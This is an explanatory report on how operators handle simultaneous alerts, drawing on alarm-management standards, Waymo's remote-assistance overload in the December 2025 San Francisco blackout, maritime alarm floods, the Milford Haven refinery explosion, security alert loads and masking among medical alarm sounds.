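# How human operators prioritise among simultaneous alerts from automated and AI systems

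## What happens when several alerts reach one person at once?

Refinery controllers, pilots, intensive-care nurses, security analysts and the remote staff who support driverless cars all rely on automated systems to signal when something needs their attention. An alert is any signal from such a system that calls on a person to attend or act, and the operator is the person who receives it and can do something about it. Even with a single alert, the operator must detect it, diagnose the cause, work out a response and carry that response out in time. A former British safety inspector points out in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* that people can fail at any of these steps even when the alarm hardware works perfectly. When several alerts arrive together, the operator must also choose which one to deal with first.

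Most of the evidence on that choice concerns alarms, which are a narrower class than alerts. Human Factors 101 defines an alarm as an audible or visual indication of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a response from a person. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also says that every alarm should have a defined response. On this view, a message that needs no response may be useful but is not an alarm. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), an industry guide better known as EEMUA 191, accordingly treats alerts, events and prompts as separate from alarms. The broad sense of "alert" covers all of these and messages from AI systems, so a finding about plant alarms does not necessarily apply to every alert.

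### One failed pump, twelve alarms

Suppose the pump that circulates cooling water around a chemical plant stops. This one fault could set off twelve alarms, and the pattern is an ordinary one. One alarm indicates that the motor has stopped. Within seconds there is a low-pressure alarm on the water main and a low-flow alarm at each of the three things the water cools, which are a reactor, a condenser and a compressor. Over the next few minutes, four temperatures pass their upper limits (the reactor's cooling jacket, the reactor's contents, the condenser and the compressor's oil). High-pressure alarms follow in the reactor and the distillation column, and the last alarm comes when the compressor shuts down automatically.

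The motor alarm is the root-cause alert, because it reports the original fault. The other eleven are consequential alerts, which are true but would not have sounded if the pump had kept running. A thirteenth alarm might come from a level sensor that has a loose wire and reports a full tank as empty. This would be a false alert, because the condition it reports is absent, but it would look like the others on the operator's screen.

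An alert's priority is the rank that engineers give it in advance, or that software gives it at the time, usually based on how severe the consequence would be and how much time is left to act. It doesn't depend on whether the alert points to the root cause. If the reactor is four minutes from a dangerous pressure and the standby pump takes ten minutes to start, the operator should cut the reactor's feed before dealing with the pump, even though the pump caused the problem. The operator can't tell what to do first from a list that ranks all thirteen alerts alike. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' professional body, describes this as a common pitfall in plants without clear rules for their alarms, where causes and effects are shown at similar priority.

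An alarm that is important at one moment can also be irrelevant at another. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) gives the example of an emergency shutdown. Once it begins, operators expect stopped pumps and low pressures, so alarms about them are useless as warnings, but operators still need to know if a valve fails to close.

On 28 March 1979 the feedwater pumps at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped, a relief valve stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the accident reported in *The Need For Change* (1979) that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators on shift, testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm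 panel away. The Commission attributed the operators' confusion to deficient training and confusing procedures as well as the alarms. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues assessed the control room from the operators' side for the nuclear regulator's inquiry, in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980). The oil and gas producers' association IOGP, in *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), dates the nuclear industry's large effort on alarm standards, methods and tools from the accident.

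### Three sources of alerts

The alarms in the pump example sound when a measurement crosses a fixed limit that an engineer has chosen. The sensor may be faulty or the limit badly chosen, but the same reading always produces the same alarm. The operator can look up the limit, compare the reading with a neighbouring instrument's, and find the response in a procedure. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate calls alarms on single measurements or single pieces of equipment "basic". It distinguishes them from aggregated alarms, which combine several basic ones, and model-based alarms, which come from a mathematical simulation of part of the process.

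Other alerts come from learned models. Developers train the software on past cases, such as records of network traffic with and without an attack, or of patients who did and did not deteriorate. The software scores each new case and sends an alert when the score passes a cut-off. The cut-off applies to an estimate of whether the condition exists, not to a direct measurement.

The third source is an autonomous system that needs a decision from a person, which can happen even when nothing has broken. A driverless car that meets a blocked lane, for example, may send a question to remote assistance staff, who answer without driving the car. The car may stand still until they answer, so the delay itself can cause harm. The questions can also come in bursts, as they did from Waymo's cars during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

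Unlike threshold alarms, alerts from learned models and autonomous systems are probabilistic, which matters for ranking them. If a model's scores are well calibrated, an alert scored 0.9 reflects a real problem nine times in ten. An operator who has a 0.9 alert for a small leak and a 0.2 alert for a fire must weigh likelihood as well as severity and time, but a priority label based only on severity and time leaves likelihood out. Requests from autonomous systems are similarly uncertain, because the software's description of the scene is an estimate that may be wrong.

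Alerts from AI systems often arrive without a reason that the operator can check. An operator who sees "Reactor temperature above 180 degrees" knows which instrument to check, but "Risk score 0.83" doesn't identify one. Some systems list the inputs that weighed most in a score, but the operator must still work out what has happened. Diagnosis then takes longer, and any other alerts have to wait.

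Errors in simultaneous alerts can coincide. Suppose each of three alerts has a one-in-ten chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are false is one in a thousand. If every error comes from a single blind spot in a shared model, so that the alerts are either all true or all false, the chance is one in ten, a hundred times as high. An operator who treats their agreement as confirmation will then be far too confident in them. The same blind spot can also stop several alerts from sounding when they should, and a fleet of vehicles running identical software can encounter the same unfamiliar condition in the same minute.

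Threshold alarms can also fail together when they share a sensor or a power supply. Engineers can usually find that shared dependence on a wiring diagram, but they tend to discover a weakness inside a learned model only after errors have occurred.

### How many alarms are too many?

The process industries have had numerical benchmarks for alarm rates since 1999, when the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published the first edition of its Publication 191. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, these were the first widely circulated benchmarks, and two later standards built on them: ISA-18.2 (2009), from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682 (2014), from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The current edition of IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), treats average alarm rate, peak alarm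 rate and alarm floods as separate measures.

According to the IChemE Safety Centre, the IEC, ISA and EEMUA publications share a target for steady running of about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator console, with about two rated sub-optimal and anything above that poor. For the worst ten minutes of an upset, the Centre gives a maximum of ten alarms under IEC and ISA and twenty under EEMUA. Human Factors 101 summarises the same 2013 edition of EEMUA 191 differently, as fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset, so the EEMUA figure for peaks needs checking against the guide itself.

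An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage them. By convention, it begins when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends only when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre's target, taken from IEC and ISA, is to spend less than 1 per cent of the time in flood.

Some publications give the limit as 6 to 12 alarms an hour, and others give it as 30. Much of this disagreement disappears when the figures are put on the same scale, as in these two gradings of average alarm rates in steady operation.

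| Average rate | Alarms per hour | Norwegian Petroleum Directorate | IChemE Safety Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per ten minutes | 6 | Very likely acceptable (below this rate) | Target |
| One per five minutes | 12 | Manageable | Sub-optimal |
| One per two minutes | 30 | Likely over-demanding | Poor |
| One per minute | 60 | Very likely unacceptable (above this rate) | Poor |

An operator should be comfortable with 6 alerts an hour, reaches the limit of comfort at roughly 12, and is likely to be overloaded at 30. A writer who wants a design goal will quote 6, and one who wants a ceiling may quote 30. The control-system vendor Emerson therefore sets both a target of fewer than 12 an hour and a limit of 18, above which the plant should act.

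The figures also imply different handling times. Six alarms an hour leave ten minutes for each, twelve leave five, and thirty leave two. The IChemE Safety Centre's target assumes that an operator needs ten minutes on average to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the process recover before taking the next alarm. The Centre presents this as an expectation, not a measurement. If alarms at a plant take only two minutes each, an operator could in theory handle thirty an hour, but would have no time for anything else.

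Averages also hide bursts. A twelve-hour shift with 72 alarms meets the target of six an hour even if 60 of them came in one hour. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate therefore grades major upsets on a separate scale. On that scale, fewer than one alarm a minute should be manageable, though perhaps not if several need a complex response. Two to ten a minute are hard to cope with, and more than ten will very likely lead the operator to stop using the alarm system. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, also puts the point at which operators abandon the system at as few as ten alarms a minute.

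I don't think these numbers should be trusted far outside large process plants, since the IChemE Safety Centre itself limits them to process industries with a centralised control room and tells others to recalibrate. They are counts of threshold alarms and don't establish how many model scores or vehicle requests one person can handle. Even in those industries, a low alarm count is not enough. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA 191 can mean cutting alarms by an order of magnitude, and still advises companies to consider factors other than the number. In a conference summary on EEMUA's website, British regulators who inspect hazardous sites report that operators misread what alarms mean or are unsure what to do about them.

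### The arithmetic of a burst

When alerts arrive faster than an operator can handle them, the order of response matters because some alerts must wait. If ten alerts arrive one minute apart and each takes three minutes to handle, an operator who deals with them one at a time in order of arrival starts the first immediately. Each later alert waits two minutes longer than the one before it, so the tenth waits 18 minutes. The average wait is 9 minutes, and the operator finishes 21 minutes after the last alert arrives.

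Ten alarms in ten minutes is exactly the peak that IEC and ISA allow, so this burst is not an alarm flood and would pass a monthly performance review. According to Chemical Engineering, operators can perhaps respond at that rate for short periods, but only if the alarms are simple, which in this example would have to mean that each takes one minute to handle.

Suppose the tenth alert is the serious one, and damage begins ten minutes after it arrives. An operator who handles alerts in order of arrival reaches it eight minutes too late. Taking it as soon as it arrives, at minute 9, saves its 18-minute wait but adds three minutes to the wait of each of the six alerts still in the queue, also 18 minutes in total. When all alerts take equally long to handle, changing the order leaves the total wait at 90 minutes and only changes which problems are delayed, so a good order delays the ones that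 can safely wait.

Root-cause alerts are the exception, because handling one can remove other work. If the tenth alert reports the stopped pump, and starting the standby pump clears the six alerts in the queue, the operator is free at minute 12 instead of minute 30. Real plants recover more slowly, and some consequences will need action in the meantime. The calculation also assumes that the operator immediately recognises the pump alert as the root cause among six others that are equally new and loud.

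## How bad does alert overload get in real operations?

Some operators have faced far more than ten alerts in ten minutes. Cruise ships have logged thousands of conventional alarms in that time, and two refinery operators in Wales once received 275 in eleven minutes. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars sent questions to remote assistance staff faster than the staff could answer them.

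### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in uncertain cases a car sends remote assistance staff a request to confirm that it can cross, and it waits until someone answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

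The fullest record of the day comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid driverless rides. Waymo (2026) answered the Commission's questions on 30 January. SFMTA filed *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) two weeks later, also on behalf of the city's emergency management, fire and police departments. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) adds text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

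| Time | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | The first traffic signals fail. For some hours Waymo's cars cross dark signals without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 PM | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own facilities have power cuts. City dispatchers begin calling its hotline for first responders | Waymo, SFMTA |
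| About 5:00 PM | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual volume, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way | SFMTA |
| 5:28 PM | City staff first call the hotline about the ambulance | SFMTA |
| 5:43 PM | Dispatchers call about a car blocking Grant Avenue, where a fire engine is trying to reach a fire. One is still on hold at 5:53 PM | SFMTA |
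| 5:46 PM | The mayor texts Mawakana about a car blocking a fire truck on Grant Avenue | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service. City staff call again about the ambulance | Waymo, SFMTA |
| 6:00 to 8:00 PM | The city receives its largest volume of reports about driverless cars | SFMTA |
| 8:24 PM | Mawakana texts the mayor that all locations are clear | Mass Transit |

Nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of rides. The problem continued after the suspension, when the city's reports peaked. Cars already waiting at intersections still needed answers, and cars heading to a depot presumably still had to cross intersections with dark signals.

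Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM. In that time they made 1,593 stops that met the Commission's definition of a "stoppage event", a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops. People had to retrieve it after the rest.

Some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote in its summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which is almost twice as many as Waymo had in the area. The average was about 1.9 stops per vehicle, but any given car could have stopped several times or not at all.

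The 1,593 stops also do not measure how many requests reached the remote assistance staff. The count excludes waits shorter than two minutes, includes stops that Waymo attributes to congestion or other drivers' behaviour, and treats a three-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. Waymo's filing does not give the number of requests or the order in which staff answered them, so the size of the queue is unknown. The company does report that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings went ahead.

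Accounts of the retrieved cars differ too. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* describes the 63 as cars stopped in intersections awaiting commands, but Waymo's figure includes cars parked out of the way of traffic. CBS News also reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. That would be a different failure from overload, because a car without a connection can't add to a queue of requests. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests, and its representatives said at the hearing that the system had been overwhelmed. Both failures may have occurred, but only overload is well documented.

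### The second queue

City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's first-responder hotline, totalling 2 hours and 36 minutes. SFMTA believes they spent a large majority of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. An ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late, and a stopped car delayed one city transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

The dispatchers answered 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with a daily average of 2,785, and most of the calls had nothing to do with driverless cars. Waymo's backlog added to their work, because waiting for the company to answer left them less time for everyone else.

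Waymo also needed information from the hotline to rank its own queue. A car in front of an ambulance and a car on an empty street can send the same request to confirm that a dark intersection is safe to cross, and the request does not indicate how urgent it is. City staff knew which car was blocking the ambulance, but they had to pass that on through the overloaded hotline.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that this is probably an undercount, because staff put emergency duties ahead of paperwork, and that the city's records can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. The clock times for individual calls are therefore stronger evidence than any estimate of the total harm.

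### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives staffing figures for 17 February, two months after the power cut. About 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 cars. The 70 include a specialist team in the United States that works with emergency crews and handles the aftermath of collisions.

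An agent answers questions from cars as they come in, rather than watching all 43 cars, and the driving software can reject the advice. The ratio of cars to agents is a poor measure of workload unless one also knows how often the cars ask and how long each answer takes. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their cars ask for help. All seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

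Some invented figures show how a ratio of cars to agents that works on an ordinary day can fail in a power cut. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one question every two hours and each answer takes a minute. The fleet then sends 25 questions a minute, which keeps 25 of the 70 agents busy. Now suppose that 400 cars in one city, about 13 per cent of the fleet, start sending a question every five minutes. Those cars send 80 questions a minute and the rest of the fleet sends about 22, so the 70 agents fall behind by roughly 32 questions in the first minute.

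More agents would help, but if a company staffs for the worst hour of the year, most of them will be idle the rest of the time. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that regulators should require backup capacity anyway. She says in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that remote staff exist for the moments when the automation does not respond as it should.

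Faster answers also carry a risk. The Markey report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The account doesn't suggest that the agent was overloaded, but it does show that a car can act on a wrong answer even though its software is free to reject it, so a company can't judge its remote assistance by speed alone.

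### What Waymo changed

Waymo's filing describes two technical changes. The first is an internal alert that goes off when requests about failed traffic signals suddenly increase. It is meant to show managers that many separate requests have one cause. On 20 December, the first signals failed at noon, requests surged at about 5 PM, and the suspension came at about 5:55 PM. Such an alert could shorten the time between the surge and the suspension. It could do less about the first five hours, when by Waymo's account the cars were coping.

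The second change lets Waymo mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there can then treat dark signals as expected and ask for confirmation less often. In the invented example, halving the 80 questions a minute to 40 would bring the fleet's total to about 62, which 70 agents could handle without a queue forming. Reordering the questions wouldn't prevent the queue, because the agents would still receive more than they could answer.

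The drawback is that a person checks fewer crossings. Waymo originally wanted those checks because a car might misread an intersection, and a blackout makes intersections more chaotic. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the agents' answers corrected a mistake, which Waymo has not disclosed in its public accounts of the outage.

At the March hearing, Waymo also told city supervisors that it had created a triage-type system for prioritising operational issues and had increased training for emergency hotline staff. SFCTA's summary doesn't explain how the system ranks issues. The company declined to tell supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would increase its capacity to respond. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, Waymo's Sam Cooper concedes that the company did poorly at answering the city and promises a line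 that stays open during large events.

The changes have not ended the city's complaints. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came for the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lurie cites reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed. There was no blackout that day, so the incident doesn't test the blackout marking, but it does suggest that a remedy designed for dark traffic signals covers only one of the ways many cars can get into difficulty together.

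### What the regulators have decided

Both California regulators looked into the outage. The Public Utilities Commission addressed it most directly in its rulemaking on driverless passenger services. In January 2026 the judge asked how many vehicles had stopped, for how long and why, and Waymo and SFMTA filed accounts in response. A separate review of Waymo's application to expand its service dealt only with disruptions in general. On 1 May 2026 Commission staff asked for more information on how the company protects riders during operational disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams, mitigations and messages to riders. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) accepted that answer as responsive and approved the expansion on 14 August.

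Commission staff issued the approval while the rulemaking was still under way, and it contains no finding on what caused the December delays or whether the remedies work. San Diego's transit agency had cited the outage in a protest against the expansion. Staff replied that the safety of driverless cars on public roads is a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. In November 2026 that department ordered Waymo off California's freeways, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to construction zones on Highway 101, a separate problem.

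San Francisco has asked the state to go beyond a written description and require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet. The city also wants companies to test those plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, if an agency requests it, on the road. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

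### Thousands of alarms at sea

The largest recent body of field data on conventional alarms comes from ships. Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies vessels, drew on more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 vessels for *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026). *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025), which Schliemann-Haug of Lloyd's Register wrote with two university co-authors, uses much of the same data and lists the number of alarms in each ship's worst ten minutes. The highest figure is 4,691, on a cruise ship, or nearly eight alarms a second.

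That ship is an extreme case even within the sample. The three cruise ships peaked at 2,401, 2,976 and 4,691 alarms in ten minutes. The other eight vessels, mostly ferries and tankers, peaked at between 21 and 408. All eleven still exceeded the international standard's limit of ten.

Reports of the study give different figures for how much data it covers. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues mention more than 2,000 hours, while MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) gives over 2,000 days. The figure in days must be right, because Lloyd's Register gives the total as just over 2,000 days, or about 48,000 hours. The conference paper itself also uses twelve months of records from a single cruise ship, which is already about 8,760 hours.

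In the conference paper, daily averages on cruise ships range from about 1,600 to 2,600 alarms, and one of those ships had more than 22,500 on its busiest day. The Maritime Executive (2026) reports about 2,600 a day as one ship's peak, but a ship that logged 4,691 alarms in ten minutes exceeded that within those ten minutes.

Most of the 40 million events can't be separate alarms sounding for the first time. Spread over 2,000 days, they come to about 20,000 a day for each ship, far above even the cruise ships' average number of alarms. The total probably includes other log entries, such as acknowledgements and conditions returning to normal.

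Researchers also watched officers at work, and during one cruise ship's departure they observed 42 alarms, 34 of which the watchkeeper silenced as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The ship's system recorded 106. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) attributes the gap to alarms that sounded simultaneously and to alarms that someone had silenced earlier without acknowledging, which on some systems don't sound again when the condition returns.

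Ships' officers received far more alarms than they estimated. Engineers on a large cruise ship estimated 22 alarms an hour, but the system logged an average of 105. On a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, researchers counted 163 alarms on the bridge in under three hours, while the officers guessed 50 to 70. Surveys that ask operators how many alarms they receive may therefore greatly understate the number.

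Interviews are better evidence of what people do when alarms overload them. Of the engine-room officers who completed the questionnaire, 38 per cent said that during a large fault they always have to accept alarms without time to read them. On some ships an engineer can acknowledge only one alarm at a time, so two engineers stop other work to silence the alarms. One officer said, "You have to decide between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe."

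A single underlying fault can set off a whole burst of alarms. When the cruise ship Viking Sky lost power off Norway in 2019, about 1,000 alarms went off within ten seconds, according to the accident report that Schliemann-Haug and colleagues quote. The everyday load has more mundane causes. On one cruise ship, the spa pool's water treatment plant set off 97,000 alarms in a year. Two hot-water tanks set off tens of thousands more because someone had fitted a pair of valves the wrong way round.

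The ten most frequent alarms made up about 39 per cent of the load on an average ship, so repairing a few faults can remove a large share of alarms. In one week aboard one ship, a researcher and the crew dealt with six of the top ten, which had accounted for about 21 per cent of alarms over the previous six months. The owner later fixed the other four, which had accounted for another 27 per cent. These percentages come from past logs, so the load falls by that much only if the repaired alarms stay quiet. They are also daily averages, and such repairs would do little to reduce the thousand alarms that follow a blackout.

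Lloyd's Register sells advice on managing alarms, so it has an interest in the problem appearing large. However, the researchers chose ships with good safety records, expecting that any trouble they found would also exist on worse ones. Eleven vessels, three of them cruise ships, can't establish a typical alarm rate for the world's fleet.

### Milford Haven, 1994

Ship logs show how many alarms arrive, but seldom what operators missed because of them. The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows both. An electrical storm that morning disturbed several of the refinery's units, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator, describes staff facing a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion. HSE's official investigation report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, found that two operators received 275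 alarms in the last eleven minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds.

A valve on the outlet of a distillation column caused the emergency. It was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the column and eventually passed into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. There it overfilled a vessel meant to catch small amounts of liquid. A corroded pipe leading from the vessel broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which caught fire and exploded. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

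The investigators criticised the number of alarms, how poorly the system ranked them, and screens that gave operators no overview of the process. With an overview, an operator could have seen that the flow into the column did not match the flow out. The alarms indicated individual symptoms, and the one reading that should have explained them was wrong. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to look for the fault, but they would still have had to doubt an indicator that appeared normal.

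HSE also concluded that the refinery had tried to keep the unit running when it should have shut it down, and had modified the flare system without properly assessing the consequences. The alarm flood was therefore one of several causes, and removing it might not have prevented the explosion.

### Security operations centres

Analysts in a security operations centre review alerts from software that looks for attacks on an organisation's computers. Some of this software applies fixed rules and some uses learned models. Figures on alert load often come from companies that sell tools to reduce it, so independent studies are more credible.

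Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21. The practitioners described very high rates of false positives, but the percentage in the title is an impression rather than a count. The interviews also showed that many of these false positives were what the paper calls "benign triggers", where the software correctly detected something unusual, such as an administrator scanning the network, but the activity was legitimate.

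The difference between false alerts and benign triggers matters for ranking alerts because better detection can remove only the false alerts. A benign trigger reports something that did happen, and the analyst has to know the organisation to see why it is harmless. Making a detector more accurate at spotting network scans, for example, would not remove alerts about harmless scans, since those scans were real.

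Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts collected over about four years at one security operations centre. The daily total ranged from 24,000 to 134,000. Harmless activity triggered roughly half the alerts, and failed attacks triggered about a quarter. About one in ten thousand was connected with a successful attack.

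Even on the quietest of those days, an alert would arrive every four seconds around the clock, too many for any team to read one by one. The total therefore counts the alerts the software produced, and people must have examined far fewer. It also comes from a single centre, and a centre that tunes its rules differently could have a very different total.

### One cause, many decisions

In San Francisco, on the Viking Sky and at Milford Haven, the alerts came in bursts because one event had disturbed many things at once. Average alert rates would have been little help in predicting these bursts. In security operations, by contrast, the main difficulty is a heavy load that never stops, although the data are daily totals and don't show how alerts cluster within an hour.

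Identifying a common cause can also help operators less in a fleet than in a plant. In a plant, correcting the original fault may clear most of the list. In San Francisco, everyone knew the root cause within hours, but each waiting car still needed its own answer, which depended on the traffic at that intersection. Only a change that applied to the whole fleet, such as marking the blackout area, could replace many of these decisions with one.

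In each setting, the alert also lacked information the operator needed to rank it. A car's request for help at a dark traffic signal did not show that an ambulance was behind the car. At Milford Haven, the alarms indicated rising levels while the screen showed the critical valve as open. A security alert for a network scan doesn't identify the administrator who ordered the scan. Operators had to look elsewhere for this information while new alerts kept arriving.

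## How well do people notice and tell apart alerts that fire together?

Operators can rank only the alerts they have noticed. They can miss a sound because another sound covers it, because it blends with a similar one, or because they are concentrating on something else. On a screen, an alert can scroll past unread. The experiments described below studied these failures using conventional alarms and plain test tones, not alerts from machine-learning models.

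### When one tone hides another

Masking happens in the inner ear. Each pitch stimulates a different place along the basilar membrane, and a loud tone makes the cells at and near its place less sensitive. People can then hear a second tone of similar pitch only if it is louder than usual. The formulas for this effect are well established, and audio compression software uses them to discard sound that listeners would not hear.

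In *A Formal Approach to Detecting and Correcting Simultaneous Masking*, Bolton (2024) applied these formulas to IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical alarm sounds. The version he studied reserves 17 short melodies for common problems. Eight are high-priority alarms with ten notes each, eight are medium-priority with three, and one is low-priority with two.

A tone becomes inaudible when its volume falls below the masking tone's volume minus two quantities. The first is a fixed margin of about 7 decibels for the notes in these melodies. The second grows with the distance between the two tones on the membrane, and it grows faster when the masked tone is the lower one. For example, an 80-decibel A at 440 hertz masks the B just above it up to about 65 decibels, but masks the G just below it only up to about 56.

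Several masking tones together hide more than their combined loudness would suggest. Under the formula Bolton uses, two equally effective tones raise the masking threshold about 9 decibels above the level for one alone, and three raise it about 14. Three tones that could each hide the B up to 65 decibels would together hide it up to about 79, which is nearly their own volume. An alarm that is audible over one other alarm may therefore become inaudible when two more sound.

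Timing matters too, because the melodies contain pauses and a note can only hide another while both are playing. Alarms can overlap in far too many ways to test them all by ear, so Bolton's team used model checking, a technique engineers use to prove that a system can never reach a bad state. The model represents each alarm as a series of notes and pauses that can start at any time. Whenever a note starts or stops, the model applies the masking formulas to everything playing. The software searches all possible starting times for an overlap that hides part or all of a chosen alarm. It either produces the exact sequence that causes the masking or proves that, under the formulas, the other alarms cannot mask the chosen one. A single search took from a few seconds to about four days.

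When all the alarms were equally loud, it took four to six others to hide a high-priority alarm completely. However, the standard allows volumes within one device to differ by 10 decibels. At that difference, two louder high-priority alarms could completely hide the general, drug delivery or equipment failure alarm, and three could hide any of the other five. Volumes can differ even more between devices because the standard sets no common reference volume. A medium-priority temperature alarm could by itself hide a medium-priority cardiac alarm that was 16 decibels quieter.

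Medium- and low-priority alarms could mask parts of a high-priority alarm but never all of it, even when the high-priority alarm was 45 decibels quieter. This result applies only to the standard's melodies. *Re-Sounding Alarms*, a review of alarm sound design, cites analyses of operating rooms and intensive care units in which sounds as trivial as a telephone masked urgent alarms.

Bolton's results are worst cases, because the search finds harmful overlaps but doesn't measure how often they would occur. Many of these overlaps depend on the alarms sharing a rhythm. When the team randomly chose the lengths of each alarm's notes and pauses, within the standard's limits, high-priority alarms could no longer hide one another completely at any volume, though they could still hide parts of one another. Bolton also advises hospitals to keep alarms of the same priority at similar volumes, because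 turning one up can hide the others.

The team tested the formulas against human hearing in two experiments, each with 28 nursing students. The students heard a single alarm note and then judged whether it was in a mix of up to three notes. They missed about a third of the notes that the formulas predicted they could hear and almost half of those predicted to be masked.

The students reported hearing the masked note in about half the trials where it was played, compared with roughly 30 per cent of the trials where it was absent. If the masked notes had been completely inaudible, the two rates should have been about the same. Bolton observes that random guessing would also miss half the notes, but the students reported a note less often than that when none was there. The formulas correctly identified notes that were harder to hear, but "masked" in these results does not mean completely inaudible.

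### Melodies that run together

Even when every note is audible, a listener may not be able to tell which alarms are playing. The eight high-priority melodies in the older standard share one rhythm, one octave range and, in practice, one tone colour, so only the order of the notes distinguishes them. When two play together, the listener has no other cue for working out which notes belong to which melody. The medium-priority versions add to the difficulty because each is the first three notes of its high-priority counterpart.

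Lacherez, Seah and Sanderson (2007) tested overlapping alarms and stated their conclusion in the title, *Overlapping melodic alarms are almost indiscriminable*. McDougall and Edworthy (2018) discuss that experiment and an earlier one from the same research group in *Soundscaping in healthcare alarm systems*. They report that nurses recognised the alarms no better than undergraduates did, and that only nurses with musical training were better at telling them apart.

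Many devices don't use the separate melodies. *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025) reports that, in practice, equipment plays the same general alarm for a breathing problem, low blood oxygen or a heart problem. Most alarms also repeat after about a minute, so a nurse who hears a second alarm must find out whether the first problem is continuing or a new one has begun. Each further problem makes this harder.

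### New sounds for medical alarms

In 2020 the standard replaced the melodies with auditory icons, which are recorded or stylised everyday sounds that resemble what they represent. A heartbeat, for example, stands for a cardiovascular problem. Edworthy and colleagues report that people identify the icons with 80 per cent accuracy after one hearing and 95 to 100 per cent after a few more. Because the icons sound so different from one another, they should also be less prone to masking than the melodies.

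The standards committees decided against spoken alarms, although these can outperform icons. A global standard would have had to specify a language, devices at the time had trouble reproducing speech, and patients and visitors would have understood every alarm.

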